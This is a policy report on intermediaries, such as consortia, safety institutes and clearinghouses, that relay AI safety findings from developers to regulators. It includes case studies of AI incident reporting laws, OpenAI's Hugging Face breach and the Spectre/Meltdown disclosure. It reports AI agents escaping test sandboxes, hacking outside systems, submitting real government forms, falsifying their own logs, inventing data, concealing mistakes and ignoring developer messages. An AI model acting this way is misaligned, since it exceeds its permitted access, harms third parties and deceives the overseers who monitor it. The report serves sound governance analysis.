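# Trusted intermediaries for passing sensitive AI safety findings from developers to regulators

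## What an intermediary does between a developer and a regulator

In AI governance, an intermediary is a body that receives safety information from companies that develop AI models and decides, at its own discretion or under a rule, what to pass on to a regulator. A regulator here means a public body that can give a developer orders, fine it or sue it. Government bodies that only test models and give advice are not regulators, though some of them act as intermediaries. Intermediaries have existed for decades in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and computer security, but have only begun to appear in AI.

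Developers know far more about their models than anyone else because they run the tests, keep the logs and see the failures first. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a company could therefore train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, with legal protection for employees who speak up. An intermediary is a less direct remedy, and makes sense only if developers will tell it things they would not tell a regulator, or not soon enough.

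### Four kinds of finding

A finding is something a developer learns about its own model that bears on public safety. It may be a dangerous capability, which is something harmful the model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. For example, a test might show that a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen.

An incident is an event in which something actually went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real computer systems during tests of hacking skill.

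A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Hoefer (2026) describes one in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

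The remaining kind of finding is a failed safeguard, a protection that did not work when the developer relied on it. One such failure led to Anthropic's four hacking incidents. Claude was told during the test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A single event can therefore yield several findings, and a report that described the break-in but left out the configuration error would omit the part most useful to other developers.

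Definitions of "incident" vary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Legal duties to report usually apply to "incidents", so whoever defines the term decides whether the duty covers something like the visa applications.

### Why developers keep findings to themselves

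*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the main deterrents to reporting: loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the fear of being the only company to disclose problems. Later events have provided concrete examples of most of these.

According to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could pursue a developer that conceals known dangers. Federal prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly let its system commit a crime, and a California law on disclosing risk assessments allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A frank written account of what went wrong would be useful evidence in any such case. No general US law obliges a developer to disclose dangerous behavior that has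 not yet caused concrete harm, so staying silent often carries less legal risk, although the Commission could penalize the concealment. Kolt and colleagues also worry that some developers may test less rigorously if the law forces them to hand over test results.

Competition also gives developers a reason not to report directly to a regulator. Competitors can learn from an incident log how a model works and what its successor will be able to do. If only one developer reports a flaw, it gets all the bad press, even when other companies' models have the same flaw.

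Talking to those other companies carries its own legal risk because antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. Firms that share details of unreleased products, or agree to hold one back, can look like a cartel. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an exchange among six large developers. The Forum, their industry body, had to design legal arrangements for the exchange, partly to ensure that it complied with antitrust law.

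What a developer tells a government may become public, because citizens can ask to see what officials receive. Australia's industry department released an email under freedom-of-information law in which OpenAI told officials that it planned to open an Australian office (DISR, 2026). The subject line was "Confidential briefing" and the text called the matter commercially confidential. The email had nothing to do with safety, and freedom-of-information laws commonly exempt some commercial secrets. Still, the case could make developers wary, because marking the email confidential did not prevent its release.

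Withholding the details of a finding can protect the public, because an exact description of how a model got past a website's defenses is also a set of instructions for attackers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organizations and much of the detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because the organizations asked. Anthropic nevertheless briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites and notified each agency. A developer can therefore withhold a finding from the public and still report it to the government. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that cites security is worried about attackers or about embarrassment, but an intermediary that has read the full account can.

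### What an intermediary does with a finding

Suppose a developer discovers that wording a request a certain way gets past its model's filter on questions about pathogens, and it tells an intermediary. Just to receive the report safely, the intermediary needs a secure channel and discreet staff, because anyone who obtains the report learns how to bypass the filter.

The intermediary then checks the developer's report, and can do so by testing the reported wording itself or asking for the logs. Developers may misreport, by accident or on purpose, and an intermediary that only relays their claims gives the regulator no more evidence than the developer's word.

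It may then de-identify the report by removing whatever would show who made it or whom it concerns. Removing the company's name is easy, but Kolt and colleagues caution that the tests a developer ran can also reveal its identity, especially in a field with only a handful of leading companies.

By analyzing reports from several developers, an intermediary can learn things that none of them could have learned alone. If one developer reports that a certain wording defeats its filters, and two others have reported the same, the fault probably lies in a method they share. The analysis also requires expertise. *The Closing Window* points out that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so a test score is hard to translate into a level of risk.

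Then the intermediary decides what to pass on to the regulator. It may have discretion, or it may have a duty to pass on, which is a rule requiring it to tell the regulator about certain findings. Much depends on how its charter is worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only half marks for information sharing because the developer's published framework said that it "may" engage governments and would "aim to" share information about dangerous capabilities. If an intermediary's charter used the same verbs, the regulator would be no better off than if it relied on the developer's own commitment.

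Warning those affected is a separate job with a different schedule. Other developers whose filters have the same flaw need to know within days, perhaps before the analysis is finished. Publication can wait, and often should, under an embargo, which is an agreed period in which everyone keeps the finding secret while the developers fix the flaw.

Few bodies take all seven of these steps, and their order affects what the regulator learns. If the intermediary de-identifies a report before passing it on, the regulator learns that a flaw exists but not whom to question about it.

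Several types of body can do this work:

- An industry consortium is an association of developers that share findings with one another under an agreement.
- A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and advises on them, usually without power to punish.
- A clearinghouse pools reports from many sources, looks for patterns and sends out the lessons, much as the US system for voluntary reports proposed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) would do.
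- An outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, examines a developer's models or records with the developer's permission.
- An ombudsman hears concerns in confidence from individuals, typically employees, and takes them up with people who can act.

### Sharing information and reporting incidents

The Forum's brief, published in May 2026, separates two activities that people often run together. Information sharing is continuous and generally voluntary. Developers, researchers and governments exchange what they know in anticipation of trouble, everyone both gives and receives, and the exchange survives only while the participants trust it. Incident reporting begins with an event that meets a written definition. The developer then notifies a designated authority, usually because a law or an agreement says it must, and the information flows one way. (The brief treats incident response, the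 work of containing and repairing the damage, as a separate matter again.)

Members of a consortium use it to share information with each other. If the consortium has a duty to pass findings to a regulator, some of what they share becomes, in effect, a report. The Frontier Model Forum warns against combining sharing and reporting in this way, because companies will rationally limit what they say in an exchange if joining it can trigger a reporting obligation. For a similar reason, it prefers to leave near misses to voluntary channels. It believes a broad mandate would hide serious reports among trivial ones and discourage early warnings.

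The Forum's members are the companies that a mandate would bind, so the advice serves their interests. It may still be right, since a reporting duty could plausibly reduce sharing, and several of the reasons for silence described above support this. But the brief gives no example of this happening among AI developers. It also says the exchange has led to concrete safety improvements, but that exchange was between the companies. The Forum is still exploring sharing with governments.

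*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief the research organization GovAI published in September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and what models do during training, testing and internal use. GovAI notes that the public heard of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators, and takes this as a sign of gaps in the existing reporting regimes. It also recommends trial safe harbors, under which those who report and meet stated conditions face reduced penalties or none.

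The disagreement is about why developers stay silent. A mandate without a safe harbor will produce late reports drafted by lawyers if developers fear the consequences of reporting, while voluntary channels will carry only what is convenient to share if developers are silent because they have no obligation. GovAI pairs a duty with a safe harbor, which assumes that both explanations are partly right. That seems more likely than either alone. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, so near misses can surface without a settled mandate, but one company's conduct in one episode is weak evidence of how other developers would act.

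### Who should receive which information

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, published an early proposal on this question for AI in 2024. They noted that existing collections of AI failures, such as the AI Incident Database with its more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harms from released systems but not near misses or vulnerabilities. Their proposal sorts what a developer knows into categories and specifies who should receive each.

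| Category | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, computing resources, planned uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, procedures that failed | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

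Under differential disclosure, an incident report that goes to rivals would describe the hazardous use but not the model's architecture or training data. Only developers that contribute information would receive any, which gives them a reason to join and prevents free-riding. The categories of information overlap, however. A technique for aligning a model (making it behave as its developers intend) is both a safeguard and a commercial asset.

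Under the proposal, other developers and outside experts might receive de-identified reports, while government bodies with good enough security should see the names. De-identification would thus protect a company's reputation among its peers but would not reduce its fear of the authorities. The proposal relies on safe harbors from liability to address that fear, and these need legislation.

The paper also says little about how the agencies that might receive a disclosure differ. Its list of possible US recipients ranges from the national AI safety institute, which tested and advised, to the Federal Trade Commission, which can take a company to court. It suggests that, for reasons of security and expertise, a developer might disclose some dangerous capabilities only to certain agencies. But it does not consider whether a company would tell an agency that could sue it the same things it would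 tell an adviser.

### Candor and accountability

Candor is how much a developer reports of what it knows, how early, and in how much detail. Accountability is whether someone with power over the developer can learn what happened and act on it. The two are easy to confuse because a full and prompt report to a regulator improves both. When something stands between the developer and the regulator, one can improve without the other, and each produces different evidence.

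The easiest sign of a developer's candor to measure is how long it takes to report what it knows. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization in June 2026, and that the company found out in August and told the authorities in September through a general email address. Only the last delay, of about a month, reflects on OpenAI's candor, since the gap from June to August depended on how well it was monitoring its models. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and conceded that it should have handled its response better. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its own investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the Forum's advice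 that reporting deadlines leave time for thorough analysis, unless the rules allow a short first notice with the full account to follow.

Fischer and Presta compare this with a case in which Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. The two delays are not strictly comparable, because the first was in telling a government and Google's was in telling the public.

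How much a developer reports is harder to judge, because outsiders rarely know what there was to report. Anthropic disclosed three of its four hacking incidents in July 2026 after searching roughly 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic could therefore have reported everything it knew in July and still given an incomplete account, and a developer that never searches would have no such incidents to report.

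After a finding arrives, accountability depends on whether the regulator knows which developer is involved, can demand the logs, and is allowed to use what it reads. Some schemes impose a use limit, a rule that bars a regulator or court from using a report against whoever made it. Under a strict use limit, a regulator may know all the facts but be unable to punish the developer unless it can prove them from another source.

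Most of what an intermediary can offer a nervous developer, such as anonymity, secrecy or protection from penalty, limits what the regulator can learn or do. The regulator need not be worse off, however, because it cannot act on a near miss it never hears about, and a de-identified warning may prompt questions it would not otherwise have asked. An intermediary should therefore be judged against what the regulator would have learned, and could have done, without one. By that standard, whether a particular body can raise candor without lowering accountability depends on what developers told it, how much of that reached the regulator, and what the regulator was then free to do.

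## Reporting straight to government: the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Without an intermediary, a regulator learns of a finding when the law requires the developer to report it, the developer volunteers it, or someone outside the company notices it. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model and other software to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI and the authorities had no intermediary between them, so the breach is a baseline for judging what an intermediary adds.

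### The duties to report

Congress has passed no law on what counts as an AI incident or how developers should report one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in September. Existing reporting duties come from individual states and the European Union.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who reports | To whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent |
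| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | DIGIT, a new state office | The same definition as in California | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, in force | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; two to 15 days under the code |

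SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded that threshold in October 2025. The statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a brief report from the developer that gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

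These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must review them, and either it or the Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The public sees only an anonymized annual summary, the first due on January 1, 2027. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, so even this direct route passes through an office that, much like an intermediary, has discretion over what it passes on.

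New York gives developers much less time. Matias and Zhang (2026) explain in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that DIGIT will enforce the law as well as monitor incidents. They warn that the RAISE Act still gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

In the EU, AI developers sign the code of practice voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Officials must protect confidential information, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the Act lets them share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements. The reporting duty took effect in August 2025,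 but the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only on August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the breach.

### Who knew, and when

Accounts of the breach differ on some dates, mainly because the agents were loose on the internet before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The likeliest sequence is this:

- In May, OpenAI detected irregular activity, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.
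- Around July 9, the agents escaped their test environment, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. The law firm dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to July 11–13, while Fortune (2026) has the whole attack starting on July 9.
- On July 13, Hugging Face stopped the attack, two days after detecting it.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced the intrusion and said that it had told law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
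- On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had done it. It had confirmed this to Hugging Face only that week, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.
- On August 26, OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, which MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarizes.

The agents were trying to steal the answers to a test of hacking skill. They took more than 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and accessed five customer datasets.

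For several days, Hugging Face knew it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI had records that could have identified the attacker but apparently had not connected them to the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI maintains that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, writes that this happened several weeks after the attack, but OpenAI publicly took responsibility eight days after the attack ended. Most of the delay therefore seems to reflect poor monitoring, and at most about a week of it reflects a lack of candor.

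The irregular activity in May is harder to judge. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the breach. If OpenAI ignored them, it failed in candor as well as safety, but it had nothing to report if it missed them. The outside investigators, including METR, agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, so their report could not show which happened.

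### Applying the duties to the breach

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the law's four incident categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. The breach injured nobody, and its financial cost was limited.

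The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena considered these conditions in July, they thought the exception for tests arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had set out to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They found it hardest to argue that a breach with so little damage showed an increased risk of catastrophe.

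Mission Local reports that the outside investigators later found stronger evidence of deception: the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The investigators' report appeared after Snow's testimony, but his office still defended the threshold, arguing that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That may be right, but an agent that falsifies the records its developer uses to monitor it seems close to what the deception category was written for. The condition about catastrophic risk could still exclude the breach.

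California's legislature chose this narrow definition. Amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that caused harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but since the attack it has called for a stronger SB 53.

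Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular. A developer must establish that an event involved deception and raised the risk of catastrophe before it has to report, but officials need the report to investigate those questions. California would also have learned little from a lower threshold alone. If OpenAI discovered its role by July 21, its report of four basic facts would have been due by August 5 at the latest, and it had already published a summary of the event by then.

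New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped either, even if the RAISE Act had been in force, because New York uses the same definition. The company whose systems the agents attacked had clearer obligations. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a victim's duties to notify people of a breach apply as before, but the law is less clear on who is responsible for an agent's acts.

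As far as GovAI's brief shows, OpenAI notified authorities under an AI incident regime in only one of these jurisdictions, the EU. The code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes cyberattacks, so it fits the event far better than California's definition. Counting from July 21, the five-day limit would have expired on July 26. The legal position was still not entirely clear, because the Act's duties concern models on the EU market and one of the two models involved was unreleased.

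### What GovAI would change

A notification does not guarantee an investigation. GovAI observes that the EU rules require neither an independent inquiry nor that developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open. GovAI makes seven recommendations. Besides extending mandatory reporting to near misses, extending it to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and trying out safe harbors, it wants policymakers to:

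- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and make sure that the industry learns the lessons.

Better tracing could have helped Hugging Face learn sooner who had attacked it. Rules on preserving data matter because the agents falsified some of the logs, and investigators would need other records to compare them with. Investigators independent of OpenAI could have asked what the company knew in May.

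One practical problem with reporting near misses is their number. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that in September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Most may turn out to be trivial, but somebody has to sort them, and an emergency-management office that receives only a few sentences about each one would struggle to do so. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymize some of their reports. This would reduce the workload and the fear of punishment, but make it harder for an official to pursue a particular developer.

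### Six more incidents and a voluntary timetable

On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and announced its own procedure for reporting such behavior. In one, an unreleased model told itself in its working notes to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. Models also concealed mistakes during training, used an internal software store as a message board, and, in two incidents, uploaded files to public websites without permission. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest incident to October 2025, so the public learned of it about eleven months later.

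Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI promises to publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. If the reviewers decide against disclosing an incident, an employee who disagrees can appeal to senior leadership.

Complex cases involving outside organizations generally go on a slower track, so neither deadline would probably apply to another breach like Hugging Face's. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but it also allows itself delays for security and legal reasons. The deadlines concern publication, and no regulator can penalize the company simply for missing a deadline it set itself. Still, the procedure covers the near misses and failed safeguards that SB 53 mostly leaves out. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and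 Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards for disclosure.

### What disclosure cost OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI surrender profits from the alleged violations, and fine each of two defendants $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count violations differently, and an order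 restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost it far more.

According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI responds that it has been transparent, since it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It also says that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

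The suit therefore relied partly on what OpenAI had volunteered. Hugging Face had revealed the attack, but OpenAI itself told the public that it was responsible. By contrast, OpenAI gave the total of more than 80 incidents to a law-enforcement office that was investigating the company. Bonta uses the voluntary disclosures mainly to show how much they left out. He is suing OpenAI over unsafe testing, misleading assurances and a public nuisance, not for reporting incidents.

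The Federal Trade Commission's case is less clear. On October 14, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas more than 50 pages long, asking for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. It is investigating possible unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers and plans to make executives testify, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI took responsibility for the breach on July 21, but also describes it on September 30 as underway "for weeks", which suggests a later start. The agency has said only that the investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

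If the earlier date is right, OpenAI's announcement cannot have prompted the investigation. The disclosures probably did help shape the subpoenas, which asked about security incidents after both companies had publicly described several. But no public evidence shows that the agency based an accusation on a voluntary report, and by early December it had brought no case against either company over these incidents.

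Both companies could reasonably conclude that being open about incidents is dangerous. Arnold and Llerena predicted in July that, while reporting remained mostly voluntary, companies that offered information would face more scrutiny than those that did not. OpenAI published more than California law required, and four months later the state used the gaps in those disclosures against the company. A company that finds an incident no outsider has seen may now see little benefit in mentioning it. Even before the breach, the policy analyst Adam Thierer had warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that incident reporting could invite litigation.

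The same events can also be seen as accountability working. Voluntary disclosure had revealed about a third of the incidents, and the state learned the larger total only by investigating. On this view, OpenAI is in court because it endangered other people's computers and misled the public, and immunity for whatever it chose to publish would reward selective disclosure. Companies that stay silent can still be sued. When Florida's attorney general sought an injunction against OpenAI in September, he cited press reports of incidents that the companies were still investigating. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, argued in the Bloomberg Government article that a well-designed reporting system would reduce legal risk, since companies in court need to show they acted reasonably.

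The accountability reading fits the California complaint better, because most of its allegations would stand even if OpenAI had disclosed nothing voluntarily. But developers respond to the risks they perceive, and neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's own procedure assures a company that reports everything of better treatment than one that reports a third of it. The suit is also too recent to show whether developers will become more guarded. The limits on what regulators can learn without a subpoena are a larger problem. California officials judged that SB 53 did not require a report of the breach. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. California obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents only after the breach was public and an official with the power to sue had begun asking questions.

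## Software vulnerabilities: the CERT Coordination Center and the Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Computer security relies more on the threat of publication than on the power to sue, which California used. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit. It is often found by a researcher who does not work for the vendor, the company that makes the product. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately, the vendor has a limited time to fix the flaw, and then the details become public.

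The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has managed such cases for more than 30 years. It belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research center that the US Department of Defense sponsors. The Department of Homeland Security has also funded its work, according to Tyzenhaus's slides *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018).

### How CERT/CC handles a report

A case goes through roughly these steps, according to CERT/CC's guidance for people reporting flaws and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*:

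1. A researcher sends a report through an online form. CERT/CC checks it and decides whether to take the case. It declines some valid reports because the flaw is minor or it lacks the staff.
2. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and forwards the report, including the researcher's name unless the researcher objects.
3. It sets an embargo, by default 45 days from its first attempt to reach the vendor. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.
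4. It helps the vendor develop and test a fix, known as a patch, and privately warns "downstream" vendors, whose products contain the faulty component. If the original vendor never answers, CERT/CC still tries to warn the downstream ones.
5. One or two weeks before the publication date, it shows a draft advisory to the vendor and the researcher. A vendor that disagrees can add its own statement.
6. On the agreed date it publishes the advisory, whether or not a patch exists.

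The vendor can negotiate the date but cannot veto publication. CERT/CC makes the final decision on its own advisories and sometimes decides not to publish one, but the researcher can go public at any time. CERT/CC defends its deadline by arguing that researchers who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often publish it themselves to force vendors to act.

This arrangement depends little on the vendor's candor, because someone else already knows about the flaw, which puts pressure on the vendor. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model does not face that pressure.

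The government can see some of these reports before publication. CERT/CC generally shares information early with people it trusts who can contribute to the solution, and its policy lists sponsors among them, along with vendors, outside experts and threatened infrastructure sites. But the policy allows this sharing without requiring it, and the sponsors are not regulators of software in the sense used here. The Department of Homeland Security wants to know about flaws mainly to protect networks and advise their operators.

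### Who knew about Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them in advance. Doing so leaves traces in the chip's fast memory. In 2017, researchers at Google and elsewhere discovered that an attacker could use these traces to infer other programs' data, including passwords and encryption keys. They called the flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Nearly all modern chips had at least one of them, and cloud computing services, where many customers share a machine, were especially exposed.

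Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities, reported the flaws to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. It normally disclosed flaws after 90 days, which would have been around the end of August. After consulting the companies, it extended the embargo to January 9, 2018, more than seven months after the first report. CERT/CC's default embargo would have ended in mid-July, although its policy allows more time for changes this fundamental.

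Companies learned of the flaws in stages. Arm learned of them on June 1, according to its chief marketing officer's testimony (Kim, 2018). Within 10 days it told the customers who design their own chips around its technology, because only they could work out whether those chips were vulnerable. Customers who use Arm's finished designs learned in January. Intel (2018) wrote to leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that it first worked on fixes with a core group of companies, then told certain computer makers and cloud providers on condition that they keep the information secret.

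Those customers included the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Chinese cloud provider Alibaba, according to *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee later confirmed that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had also known before the public did.

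The Department of Homeland Security's emergency response team, US-CERT, and CERT/CC both learned of the flaws from the news on January 3, 2018, after press reports had forced the companies to disclose them six days early. The White House's top cybersecurity official said that the National Security Agency had not known either. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that the House committee wrote to Intel, AMD, Arm, Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that their replies showed none had told US-CERT or CERT/CC beforehand.

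Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, told the Journal it was a "near certainty" that Beijing knew, because Chinese authorities routinely monitor such communications. Alibaba said the idea that it might have shared the information with the authorities was baseless, and Lenovo pointed to its nondisclosure agreement. Security researchers had no evidence that anyone had misused the information. The public record therefore shows that Chinese companies learned of the flaws before the US government, but not that the Chinese government did.

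### Why nobody told Washington

The largest vendors could organize their discussions without CERT/CC. In simpler cases, a coordinator or vendor speaks to each affected company separately. In a letter to Congress quoted by Tyzenhaus, Microsoft argued that a case this complicated could require the companies to talk directly, through conference calls, meetings and private mailing lists. CERT/CC normally brings in the government, so leaving it out also removed the usual way officials would have found out.

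No company thought it was responsible for telling the government about the flaws. Google saw itself as a neutral finder and left that decision to the vendors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry*. The software companies mostly said the responsibility lay with the chipmakers.

Intel gave the fullest defense of the secrecy, arguing that only companies able to develop or install fixes needed to know, and that telling anyone else would make a leak more likely before the fixes were ready. It had seen no sign of attacks. An attacker could exploit the flaws only by running malicious code on the target machine. Intel thought this would be difficult on most industrial control systems, so it judged the risk to critical infrastructure to be low. It also argued that even if some equipment was vulnerable, warning its operators would not have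 produced a fix any sooner.

Intel also wrote that it had planned to brief governments before January 9, but the leak came first. In the Reuters article *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws*, Nellis gives a somewhat different explanation, writing that Intel saw no need to tell US authorities about the flaws because hackers had not exploited them. Both accounts could be true if Intel planned only a courtesy briefing at the last moment, which would have given officials little time to prepare.

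Art Manion, who managed CERT/CC's vulnerability analysis, told the Senate that vendors had cited fairness as another reason not to tell any government in advance (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). A company that sells worldwide has to decide which governments to tell, and those governments may be its customers as well as its regulators. Nothing in Intel's letter suggests that the company feared punishment, and a 2015 law already gave companies some protection from liability for sharing threat data with the government.

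CERT/CC's record weakens the argument about leaks, which is the strongest part of the defense. Across 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of no leaks caused by the Department of Homeland Security's response teams and only a few caused by organizations that CERT/CC had notified. Public information about the flaws began to appear in November 2017 even though the government had been excluded, and Manion thought a case this large was never likely to stay secret through a long embargo.

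Intel is probably right that early warning would not have sped up the fixes, but officials needed time to work out what to tell hospitals, power companies and government offices on the day the news broke. US-CERT initially linked to an advisory saying that the only complete remedy was to replace the chip, and later told users to install patches instead. CERT/CC's guide to disclosure cites the case as an example of late notice leaving coordinators rushing to understand the problem, which can lead to bad advice.

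Some smaller companies were in the same position. Joyent, a cloud provider owned by Samsung, complained that others had had a six-month head start. Some early patches also made computers unstable or stopped them from starting, and one for older versions of Windows opened a new security hole that let any user take full control of the machine. Manion attributed these problems partly to the technical difficulty and partly to the lack of warning, so warning more companies would have prevented only some of them.

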